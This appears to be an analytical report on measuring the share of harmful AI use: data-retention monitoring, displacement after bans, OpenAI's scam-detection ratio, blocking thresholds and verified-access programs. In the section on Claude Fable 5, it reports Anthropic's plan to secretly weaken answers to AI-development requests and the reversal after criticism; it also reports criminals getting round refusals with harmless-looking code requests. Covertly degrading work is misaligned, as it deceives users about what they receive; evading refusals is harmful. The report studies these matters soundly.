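Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which an AI company deletes each request and answer after processing it. Automated checks can still examine each request as it arrives, but the company has nothing to sample afterwards. The rules for the most capable models changed twice in 2026.

From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of data retention for every customer using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those using them through another company's cloud. Anthropic explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. The policy let eligible customers keep zero retention on older models, so the use that is hardest to see could continue with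 those models.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that it would keep offering zero data retention and add automated checks across related requests. The content stays on the customer's systems, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Its staff can't view the content even after the checks flag it, except for images that may show child sexual abuse.

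Anthropic softened its rule two weeks later. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the records in the customer's cloud account and sends any flags to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. It reached public beta in November. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the content, and the case files sent to customers contain no prompts or answers.

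These systems should catch more misuse than checks on single requests, but they make it harder to measure what share of use is misuse. A company that can't read flagged conversations can't work out how many flags are wrong, and when a harm is rare, more than half may be wrong. Customers could report how many flags they had confirmed without revealing any content, though a bank may be reluctant to tell a supplier about fraud by its employees. Customers would also have to count misuse by people separately from cases in which an AI agent went beyond its instructions, since the monitoring covers both.

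Harm isn't necessarily common in this gap. Large banks and hospitals know who their employees are and already monitor them, so the harmful share of their AI use may well be lower than that of anonymous consumers. The main reason to doubt this is that outsiders may use stolen credentials.

### Other companies' services and private computers

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A person with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, so no company has a record of the conversations or an account to ban.

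In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year malicious groups would run their models locally, which would end the usefulness of threat intelligence reports because "we won't have this kind of visibility". Not all of them had done so by August 2026, when Anthropic was still disrupting operations. But a group that had moved entirely to its own computers would not appear in Anthropic's report, so the report can't show how many have moved.

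Download counts would help little, because a single downloaded copy of a model may belong to a hobbyist who tries it once or to a service with a million users.

Even when all the activity takes place on company systems, each company sees only its own part. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that it makes up only part of the world of AI, and it welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that show more of it. By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding groups that seemed to use several models. One propaganda operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators.

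Splitting a harmful task across several AI systems can hide it from each company. A fraudster might ask one chatbot to translate a polite payment reminder, ask another to build a login page, and use a private model to add the false bank details. Both chatbot companies would correctly label their conversations harmless, so their combined count of harmful conversations would still be zero. If both companies recognised the fraud, the combined count would include the same scheme twice.

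### When a ban moves the problem

A ban can lower a company's share of harmful use while much of the activity moves elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. In the table, two invented services each handle a million conversations. Service A then bans accounts responsible for 600 harmful conversations a month, and their owners move 480 of those to service B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
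| Harmful conversations on A | 1,000 (0.10%) | 400 (0.04%) |
| Harmful conversations on B | 1,000 (0.10%) | 1,480 (0.15%) |
| Both services | 2,000 (0.10%) | 1,880 (0.09%) |

Service A can truthfully report that its share fell by 60%, but the total fell by only 6%. If the 480 conversations had moved to private computers instead, even the combined records of both services would have shown a drop of 30%.

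It is unclear how much displacement happens. Mishcon de Reya suggests that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, but offers no measurement. Some people return to the service that banned them, as the Russian propaganda operation did with ChatGPT. Others may give up or settle for a weaker model, and in either case the ban does some good. Companies could learn more by comparing weekly counts to see whether a large round of bans at one is followed by a rise at the others.

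Safeguards can also drive away harmless customers. Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that Fable's safeguards interrupted routine security work, and it expects the retention rule to deter some people who care about privacy. If a tenth of harmless users leave a service where 0.1% of use is harmful, the harmful share rises to 0.11% with no increase in misuse.

### How large the total could be

The share of harmful use across all AI systems is a weighted average:

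total share = observed fraction × observed share + unobserved fraction × unobserved share

Suppose companies can observe 80% of all AI use, and 0.1% of what they observe is harmful. The harmful share of all AI use could then be anywhere from 0.08% to about 20%, depending on how much of the unobserved use is harmful.

| Harmful share of unobserved use | Total share | Fraction of all harmful use that is unobserved |
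|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | None |
| 0.1%, the same as observed use | 0.10% | 20% |
| 1%, ten times worse | 0.28% | 71% |
| 10%, a hundred times worse | 2.08% | 96% |
| 100% | 20.08% | 99.6% |

Without assumptions about unobserved use, the total harmful share could be anywhere from 0.08% to 20.08%. The observed data can't rule out the top figure, though it is implausible because many people run private models to protect business secrets or save money.

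Better classifiers or larger samples would barely narrow this range, because its width equals the fraction of use that is unobserved. If companies could observe half of that use, the range would still be 10 percentage points wide. Good evidence that at most 1% of unobserved use is harmful would narrow the range far more, to between 0.08% and 0.28%.

The 80% is also an assumption, because nobody has counted AI use on private machines. If 1% of unobserved use is harmful, the harmful share of all use is 0.15% when companies observe 95% of use and 0.46% when they observe 60%.

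Investigations that start from the victim could provide some of the missing evidence. Police who seize fraudsters' computers, and specialists who examine break-ins, could record which AI tools they find. If a quarter of AI-assisted frauds involved only private models, 900 frauds visible to AI companies would imply about 1,200 in total. This estimate assumes that fraudsters who get caught use the same tools as those who don't.

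### What surveys can add

Surveys can cover all the AI systems a person uses, whichever company runs them. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. They asked participants whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether they had tried to get the answer anyway.

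About a quarter of the 906 people (231) had tried to get round a refusal. Among the people who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question, the share was about two thirds. That is much higher than any share of harmful use that AI companies have published, but it measures how many people tried to get round a refusal, not how much use was harmful.

Getting round a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information were about equally common motives, and many people had more than one. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert question whether most of this should be called "jailbreaking", the usual word for getting round a model's restrictions.

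The figure also counts people who had ever tried, not conversations. If 100 people each have 250 conversations a year, and 25 of them each try in two of those conversations, then 25% of people have tried but only 0.2% of conversations involve an attempt. The survey didn't establish how often the attempts worked.

Of the survey's 906 participants, 840 used ChatGPT and 322 used Microsoft's Copilot, so at least 256 used both. Six named Falcon and three named Galactica, whose weights can be downloaded, though these participants may have used the models through a website. These numbers suggest that few ordinary users ran private models in 2024. They are too old to describe 2026, and they are little help in estimating criminal use, because criminals are unlikely to admit to fraud in a survey.

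Survey researchers can make admissions safer by having each person secretly flip a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" is incriminating, but researchers can still estimate how many people have done the thing in question. If 55% answer "yes", the estimate is about 10%. With 10,000 participants, that estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the method could measure attempts to get round refusals, but not something that one person in 1,000 does.

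### Public collections of conversations

Outsiders can read the chatbot conversations in two public collections, WildChat (published in 2024) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (published in 2023). Given their age, they are best treated as a historical record of how some people used early chatbots.

The users of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were also unusual. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found topics markedly different from those on Claude.ai. WildChat, which offered free access to a chatbot, contained many requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test what models would do, including a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content".

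The harmful share in either collection could be higher or lower than in ordinary use. Free access attracts people who want to experiment, which would raise the share. Anyone planning a real fraud has reason to avoid a service that publishes its conversations, which would lower it. The two effects may not cancel out, and the collections probably overrepresent abusive fiction and underrepresent crime.

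### Estimating unseen operations from overlaps

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. Suppose they catch 60 fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch 50 and find marks on 10. A fifth of the second catch is marked, so the 60 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the total, which makes 300. The method is called capture–recapture:

estimated total = first catch × second catch / number in both

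Two AI companies' lists of malicious operations could serve as the two catches. If company A finds 60 operations, company B finds 50, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is again 300. Together the companies have found 100, so about 200 would be undiscovered.

Cases at different companies do overlap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes groups, apparently from China, that used or tried to use models from both OpenAI and another American lab. But the method's assumptions hold much better for fish populations than for people who misuse AI.

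The estimate assumes that the two companies catch operations independently, but companies such as Anthropic exchange intelligence with partners. Suppose A tells B about 15 operations that B would otherwise have missed. B's list grows from 50 to 65 and the overlap from 10 to 25, so the estimate falls from 300 to 156, although the number of operations hasn't changed. The estimate is also too low because both companies tend to catch careless groups and miss careful ones.

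Operations that use only one company's models make the estimate too high. Suppose 100 operations use only company A's models, 100 use only company B's and 100 use both, and each company finds 30% of the operations on its own service. Each company will list 60 operations, about nine of which will be on both lists, so the estimate will be about 400 (60 × 60 / 9) instead of the true 300.

Companies' published lists also use different names for the same group, so readers may miss an overlap, which makes the estimate too high. Operations start and stop between reports. Companies also publish only selected cases, so an operation that two companies found may appear in one report or neither. Because these errors bias the estimate in different directions, the published overlaps can't provide even a reliable minimum for the number of undiscovered operations.

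Companies could do better by giving a trusted third party their full lists, with dates, and marking which leads came from another company. The third party could then set aside the shared leads and, with three or more companies, estimate some of the remaining dependence between the lists. The result would still exclude groups that work only on private computers. It would also count operations, so converting it to a share of conversations would require knowing how many conversations each undiscovered operation involved.

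## Comparing helpful with harmful uses of the same ability

Many AI abilities are dual use, meaning they serve both helpful and harmful ends. For example, a chatbot that can write a convincing fake text message from a bank can usually also spot one. Even a complete count of harmful uses would leave out the helpful uses of the same ability. The dual-use ratio compares the two by dividing the number of helpful uses by the number of harmful uses.

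OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 threat report that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers were using it for scams.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The threat report doesn't explain how OpenAI counted either kind of use, and it omits the unit of count, the period and the sample size. At a company event that month, recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), its lead scams investigator, Jack Stubbs, said his team had done the analysis "over the last couple of weeks" and had found up to three times as many scam-detection interactions as interactions with scammers. The only absolute number comes from an OpenAI newsletter, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, which puts "scam checks" at around 15 million messages a month worldwide.

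OpenAI also described the two sides differently from one account to the next. The table includes Dreazen's *Event Recap* (2025), the company's written summary of the event.

| Account | Helpful side | Harmful side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, late September | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | 3 to 1 |
| Stubbs at the event, 1 October | Scam-detection interactions | Interactions with scammers | Up to 3 to 1 |
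| Stubbs, moments later | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | 3 to 1 |
| Dreazen, 3 October | Scam-detection interactions | Attempts by scammers | 3 to 1 |
| Threat report, October | Uses to identify scams | Uses for scams | Up to 3 to 1 |

The ratio of helpful to harmful use depends on whether it counts messages or people. Suppose 7.5 million people sent the 15 million messages, two each, and 10,000 scammers sent 5 million, 500 each. The ratio is then 3 to 1 by message and 750 to 1 by person. Two of the descriptions seem to divide the number of people by the number of scammers' messages, which would give 1.5 to 1.

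The word "attempts" may also cover requests that ChatGPT refused. If ChatGPT refused 2 million of the 5 million, there were five scam checks for every scam request it answered. In that case, the published ratio would make ChatGPT look worse than it is.

"Up to" weakens the claim considerably because it sets only a maximum. A true ratio of 2 to 1, or even 1 to 1, would be consistent with it. OpenAI may have had a range of estimates and published the highest, but it doesn't explain the wording. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the threat report, kept the qualifier, while Scripps News dropped it and reported that ChatGPT identifies scams three times more often than it creates them.

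Dividing the amount of helpful use by the maximum ratio gives a minimum for harmful use. If the ratio compares numbers of messages and the 15 million counts the helpful ones, scammers sent at least 5 million messages a month. With 800 million weekly users sending 21 messages each a week, ChatGPT would have received about 73 billion messages a month, so at least 0.007% of them were for scams. This estimate is very rough, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything closer to the share of ChatGPT use that serves scams.

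OpenAI also does not appear to have updated the ratio. Its *Scam operations* (2025), the web version of the case study, repeats it word for word. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network and gives no new figure.

### Scammers hide and their targets don't

People who want to check whether a message is a scam usually say so. OpenAI's newsletter suggests pasting in the message and asking "Does this look like a scam?", and a classifier can easily recognise that question.

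Scammers' requests mostly look like ordinary work. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, Stubbs says scammers most commonly misuse ChatGPT for "basic translation work", translating a victim's message and getting help with the reply. A Nigerian operation in the October report asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads, which a marketing agency might also ask. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign dormitory places. Making the schedules would count as "interactions with scammers" but might not count as use "for scams".

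Stubbs says his team looks for patterns of behaviour because single messages are so ambiguous. The harmful side of the comparison can therefore include only scammers whose pattern OpenAI has noticed or whom someone else has pointed out. The July 2026 investigation, for example, began with a lead from WhatsApp.

Leaving aside false alarms, the correction for missed uses is:

true ratio = measured ratio × (recall for harmful uses / recall for helpful uses)

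If OpenAI finds every scam check but only half of the scammers' use, the true ratio of scam checks to scammers' use is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 to 1. The table applies the same correction to the 15 million checks.

| Scam use that OpenAI finds | True scam use per month | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 million | 3 to 1 |
| Half | 10 million | 1.5 to 1 |
| A third | 15 million | 1 to 1 |
| A tenth | 50 million | 0.3 to 1 |

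OpenAI may miss some helpful uses too, because some people who need a warning about a scam don't ask for one. In one test question from F-Secure's *AI can answer almost anything but can it spot a scam*, a user who got a text message about a penalty wants to know how to pay a tax bill at a Bitcoin ATM. A chatbot that warns this user has helped, but a classifier that looks for people asking about scams would miss the conversation. If OpenAI finds 75% of the helpful uses and 50% of the harmful ones, a measured ratio of 3 to 1 means a true ratio of 2 to 1.

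A real investment firm's translations can resemble a scammer's and be wrongly counted as harmful. A scammer can also paste in a draft and ask whether it looks like a scam, which would probably count as a helpful use. The published ratio of helpful to harmful uses is more likely to be too high than too low, because only scammers have a reason to hide their purpose.

Better detection would make the ratio look worse even if people used ChatGPT in the same way. If the true ratio is 1.5:1 and OpenAI goes from detecting 50% of scam use to 80%, the measured ratio falls from 3:1 to about 1.9:1.

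### From a ratio to a net effect

Even a correct ratio doesn't show whether an ability does more good than harm. That also depends on how much each use matters:

net effect = helpful uses × average benefit − harmful uses × average damage

The average benefit of a helpful use and the average damage from a harmful one are both measured against a world without the AI. The benefit of a scam check is the loss it prevents. The damage from a harmful use is only the uplift, the extra loss due to AI. With three helpful uses for every harmful one, the net effect is negative if an average harmful use does more than three times the damage that an average helpful use prevents. At 1.5 to 1, the threshold is one and a half times.

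The average benefit of a check is probably small, because people who check a message are already suspicious, and many would otherwise have deleted it or asked a relative. According to OpenAI's newsletter, US victims of investment scams lost an average of $9,000 each in 2024. If one check in 1,000 prevents a loss of that size, the average benefit is $9 per check. With three checks for every harmful message, benefit and harm would then be equal if each harmful message did an average of $27 in damage.

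Now suppose scammers send ChatGPT 200 messages for each victim who loses $9,000. That is $45 per message, well above $27. But scammers defrauded people long before chatbots existed, and if AI accounts for only a tenth of the loss, the damage is $4.50 per message. With 15 million checks a month, the net effect is:

| Part of the loss due to AI | 5 million scam messages | 10 million scam messages |
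|---|---|---|
| All of it | −$90 million | −$315 million |
| A tenth | +$113 million | +$90 million |

Missing half of the scam use changes only the size of the result here. Whether the result is positive or negative depends on the comparison with a world without AI, and there is little evidence on that comparison.

Scripps News reports that Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in its cases. This suggests that AI accounts for only part of the losses from scams, but that part can still be large. If translation software lets the same staff handle twice as many targets, losses could roughly double without any new kind of scam.

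AI may also be more persuasive than the people it replaces. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer builds trust before exploiting it. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. This kind of experiment makes the right comparison, but it applies best to scams in which AI runs the conversation, whereas OpenAI's cases mostly involve people using AI to translate and draft.

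Some operations combine AI with other methods. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam called "Date Bait", in which an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent Indonesian men on to Telegram, where human operators took part in the conversations. OpenAI thinks targeted social media ads were a major reason people engaged with the scam, and scammers could have bought those ads without AI.

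### One text sent to thousands

The output of a single harmful request can reach many people. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes an operation that used ChatGPT to write short messages in six languages promising high pay for trivial tasks, such as liking social media posts.

Suppose a scammer makes one AI request for a scam text and sends the result to 50,000 phones. A hundred recipients ask ChatGPT about it, so there are 100 requests to check the text for every request to write it. The text would fool 25 people into paying $300 each, but five of them check with ChatGPT first and keep their money, so 20 pay. Without AI, the scammer would have written a clumsier text that fooled 15.

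The harmful request therefore adds ten potential victims, or $3,000 in damage, and the checks prevent $1,500 of losses, leaving a net loss of $1,500 despite 100 helpful uses for one harmful use. If the scammer sends the same text to ten times as many phones, the ratio of helpful to harmful uses rises to 1,000 to 1, and the net loss grows to $15,000.

Something like this probably happens in practice. Stubbs says that for every scam operation his team had disrupted in the previous few months, people had also asked ChatGPT about the same scam. Some helpful uses therefore exist only because of harmful ones, and a wave of scams written with ChatGPT could improve its ratio of helpful to harmful uses.

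### Requests that the model refused

A refused request usually does no damage, so the formula can include refusals as long as the average damage includes them too. For example, if scammers make 100 requests, ChatGPT refuses 40, and the other 60 cause $50 of damage each, the total damage is $3,000, or an average of $30 across all 100 requests. If 300 checks for scams prevent $8 of damage each, they prevent $2,400 in total, and the net effect is −$600.

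An analyst who counts all 100 harmful attempts will find a ratio of 3 helpful uses to 1 harmful use and an average damage of $30. An analyst who counts only the 60 answered attempts will find a ratio of 5 to 1 and an average damage of $50. Both will get a net value of −$600. But combining the 60 answered attempts with the $30 average wrongly gives +$600. This mistake would be easy to make with OpenAI's ratio because nobody outside the company knows whether it includes refusals.

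A refusal doesn't always prevent the harm. The February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The refused request counts as zero damage in the formula, whatever the campaign achieved, because ChatGPT added nothing to the plan.

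Russian-speaking criminals in the October 2025 report couldn't get malware by asking for it directly, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. A count of harmful uses could miss these later requests, which led to the damage, while including the refused requests that did none.

### When one use outweighs the rest

A single disaster can also outweigh the benefits of millions of helpful uses. Suppose three million helpful uses prevent $20 of damage each and one million harmful uses cause $10 each, for a net benefit of $50 million. If one of those harmful uses also leads to a $1 billion disaster, the average damage per harmful use rises from $10 to $1,010 and the net effect becomes a loss of $950 million, even though the ratio of helpful to harmful uses is still 3 to 1.

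A random sample of 10,000 harmful uses would have only a 1% chance of including the disastrous one, so the analyst would almost always estimate the average damage at $10.

Counts of ordinary uses leave out the risk of a rare disaster. This matters less for scams than for hacking or dangerous biology, where a single success could harm many people at once. For those abilities, it makes more sense to estimate the chance and cost of a disaster separately. For example, a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

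### Why publish such ratios at all

The best reason to publish dual-use ratios is that the public record is otherwise almost entirely about abuse. Without its scam estimate, readers of OpenAI's October 2025 report would have learned about criminal networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, but not that ChatGPT was also helping people avoid scams "millions of times a month".

The helpful count is useful even without the ratio because it shows how much demand there is for a defence. In a September 2025 survey of 1,034 American adults, cited in OpenAI's newsletter, 67% said they would be likely to use a free, simple tool to spot scams, and 36% had already used AI for this. Older Americans were more worried about scams than other adults, and 64% of them said they would be likely to use such a tool, but only 16% had used AI to spot a scam. OpenAI responded with a tutorial for older people, made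 with the American organisation AARP.

Stubbs goes further and argues that giving everyone an easy way to check messages will prevent far more harm than banning scammers. He may be right, but we can't tell from the ratio, because it compares checks with scam use rather than with bans. OpenAI estimates that Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. If one check in 1,000 prevents a loss, 300,000 checks a month would protect as many people as stopping one operation with 300 monthly victims, provided the scammers don't start again.

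A company that publishes a ratio has an interest in a flattering one. OpenAI could make its figure much more useful by publishing the two counts behind it separately and in the same unit, listing refusals on their own, and estimating how much scam use it misses.

Victims could supply some of the missing information about damage. In 2026 OpenAI and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance launched Scam.org, which checks suspicious messages in more than 50 languages and directs victims to support services. According to Fox News, people can also use it to report scams to the alliance. If the reports recorded how much money people lost and whether they had checked the message first, researchers could begin to estimate how much loss an average check prevents.

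## Whether these ratios can guide policy

AI companies usually decide about one kind of request at a time, such as requests to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). They rarely have to choose between offering an ability to everyone and offering it to no one. The harmful share can be useful for deciding how to handle one kind of request if it is measured on those requests and the damage isn't too extreme.

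### A threshold for blocking

Let h be the harmful share of one kind of request, B the benefit of serving a legitimate request and L the damage from serving a harmful one. If the company serves them all, the average benefit is (1 − h) × B and the average damage is h × L. Blocking them all is better when the damage is larger than the benefit, which is when:

h > B / (B + L)

In the table, B is 1. The last column shows how many randomly chosen requests people would have to check, without finding a harmful one, to be 95% confident that the harmful share is below the threshold.

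| Damage L | Block if the harmful share is above | Requests to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 17% | 17 |
| 100 | 1% | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

A rough estimate of the harmful share is enough if a harmful request does five times as much damage as a legitimate one does good. If it does 10,000 times as much, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, which is near or below what current methods can measure because a classifier's false alarms alone can exceed that rate.

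Better measurement also won't settle a wide disagreement about L. If the measured share is 0.01%, someone who thinks L is 1,000 times B would serve the requests, because their threshold is 0.1%, while someone who thinks L is 100,000 times B would block them, because their threshold is 0.001%. Neither would change their decision if the true share turned out to be 0.02%.

L counts only the model's uplift, so it changes as other tools improve. Anthropic tries to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but is willing to let it find the ones they can. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021, as an example. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious that month but would get the lowest rating today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

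### Which share to use

The share in the formula is the share for the kind of request that the company might block. In this invented example, 0.01% of all requests are harmful:

| Kind of request | Requests | Harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Write an exploit | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Everything else | 999,450 | 5 | 0.0005% |
| All requests | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

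A company that applies the rule to the overall share blocks nothing unless L is about 10,000 or more. If it applies the rule to each row instead, it blocks ransomware when L is 5, and both ransomware and exploits when L is 100.

Studies of banned accounts can't supply these shares on their own. Guru and colleagues counted 54 banned accounts that had used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. Professional security testers do the same thing with the network owner's permission. The harmful share of accounts would be 50% if 54 testers' accounts had also done this, and 1% if 5,346 had.

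The rule also has to count only the people a block would stop. Suppose a block stops every legitimate user but only a fifth of the harmful ones, because the others reword their requests or switch to another model. The damage prevented is then a fifth of L, and with L at 5 the threshold rises from 17% to 50%. Criminals have strong reasons to keep trying, so this adjustment could often be large.

If a developer sends a request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with many requests to Fable 5, B and L become the differences between what the two models would provide. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" in June 2026 triggered the switch. This was clearly a false alarm, but the user lost much only if the weaker model explains proteins much worse.

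### Checking who is asking

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups, which are prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Anthropic says the prohibited group, which includes ransomware and attacks on power supplies, is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the techniques in this group, such as evading detection software, but Anthropic blocks them because the potential damage is so high. Under the threshold rule, L affects this decision more than h does.

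High-risk dual-use requests include writing exploits and penetration testing, which is breaking into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The wording of a request doesn't show whether the person has permission, so a company can divide these requests by checking who is asking.

Take the 500 exploit requests from the table, with L at 100. Suppose identity checks admit the people behind 400 of the 450 legitimate requests and two of the 50 harmful ones.

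| Policy | Legitimate requests served | Harmful requests served | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | 450 | 50 | −4,550 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve verified users only | 400 | 2 | +200 |

The harmful share is 0.5% among verified users, below the 1% threshold, and 49% among everyone else. But if a thief takes over one verified account and makes three harmful requests, the verified share rises to 1.2% and the net value falls to −100.

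Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for the company's newer models. Individuals can get only the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware, and they must show government photo ID. Red Team Access, for penetration testing and writing exploits, is for organisations that can show evidence such as professional accreditation or a redacted test report. It covers up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids, covers up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. All three levels prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

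OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), OpenAI's ordinary models block most cybersecurity prompts, and Daybreak removes many of those filters for approved users. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes two levels. Blue offers a general model with adjusted safeguards, and Red offers specialised models for riskier research. OpenAI admits in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

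Both companies also guard against stolen accounts. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and will require a phishing-resistant form at every level from 15 December 2026. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members of OpenAI's trusted-access program have needed a physical security key since September.

Verification delays some legitimate users and excludes others, and a harmful share doesn't measure either effect. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is making Red Team decisions take longer. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. The amount of misuse each company finds among the people it admits would be the best evidence of whether the checks work, but neither company appears to have published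 that or how many applicants it rejects.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety. In the card, Anthropic disclosed that it would deliberately weaken Fable's answers, without telling users, when they asked for help developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. For requests about hacking or biology, it would instead switch to a less capable model and show users a notice.

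*Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (Noqta, 2026) reports that the limits affected roughly 0.05% of tasks, citing Fortune. That number appears to be wrong. Fortune's article on the reversal, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), gives 0.03% of traffic. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), gives the same figure and adds that the affected traffic would be "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

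Anthropic estimated that its safeguards would affect 0.03% of traffic. This figure doesn't measure the share of requests that were harmful or the share that Anthropic would restrict by mistake. The quoted passage doesn't define "traffic", which could mean requests, sessions or the amount of text.

The restriction could be severe for the few organisations it affected. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, then 0.03% of all traffic would be 30% of theirs. If they each sent 100 times as much as the average organisation, it would be 0.3% of theirs. To show the burden of such a rule, a company would have to publish the share for the affected group as well as for everyone.

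Most of the objections would have applied at any percentage. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (both quoted by Goldman). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. The Next Web (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had complained that Fable was degrading its work on running AI models efficiently.

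The threshold is also higher if the company weakens answers secretly instead of refusing openly. A researcher who is refused can look for help elsewhere, but one who doesn't know an answer was weakened may build on it. Suppose this does damage worth 4, on top of the lost benefit of 1. With L at 5, the company should then weaken answers secretly only if more than 50% of requests are harmful, compared with 17% for an open refusal.

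Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that hidden safeguards can be narrower because people can't probe them for weaknesses. Visible ones have to be more robust, which the company warned might mean more false positives. The 0.03% estimate may therefore not apply to the new version. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) omits the estimate from its description of the safeguards and says only that they should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research".

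The restriction remained, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports two reasons for keeping it: Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, and the company doesn't want foreign adversaries to erode America's lead in chips and the software that runs them. People who reject these reasons would count much of the restricted use as helpful, and so calculate a different harmful share from the same records.

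### Cryptocurrency

Governments have faced similar questions about other dual-use technologies, including Bitcoin. Published estimates of the illegal share of Bitcoin transactions have ranged from less than 1% to nearly half. Bitcoin ought to be an easier case than AI because anyone can analyse its public ledger, but the ledger doesn't name the people behind the transactions.

The best-known high estimate comes from *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019). Foley and colleagues started with users they could link to crime, such as those whose bitcoin the authorities had seized or who had dealt with known illegal markets. They then inferred who else was probably involved from trading partners and patterns of behaviour. They concluded that about a quarter of bitcoin users were involved in illegal activity, which was worth around $76 billion a year and made up 46% of transactions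 but only about 23% of dollar value.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and businesses, publishes much lower figures. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), it counted $40.9 billion flowing to illicit addresses in 2024, about 0.14% of transaction volume by its estimate.

| | Foley and colleagues | Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Bitcoin, up to April 2017 | Many cryptocurrencies, 2024 |
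| Unit | Transactions | Dollar value |
| Counts as illegal | Known offenders and users who resemble or trade with them | Addresses identified so far |
| Share | 46% | 0.14% |

The estimates' methods differ most in how they treat unidentified offenders. Foley and colleagues tried to infer how many there were, so their estimate could wrongly include innocent people who traded with criminals. Chainalysis counts offenders only once it has evidence, so its figures are minimums. AI companies face the same choice when they decide whether to count only the abuse they have confirmed.

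The ratio also depends on the period it covers. Foley and colleagues found that the illegal share of bitcoin activity fell as mainstream interest in bitcoin grew. Speculators can lower the share by trading more, even if criminals trade as much as before.

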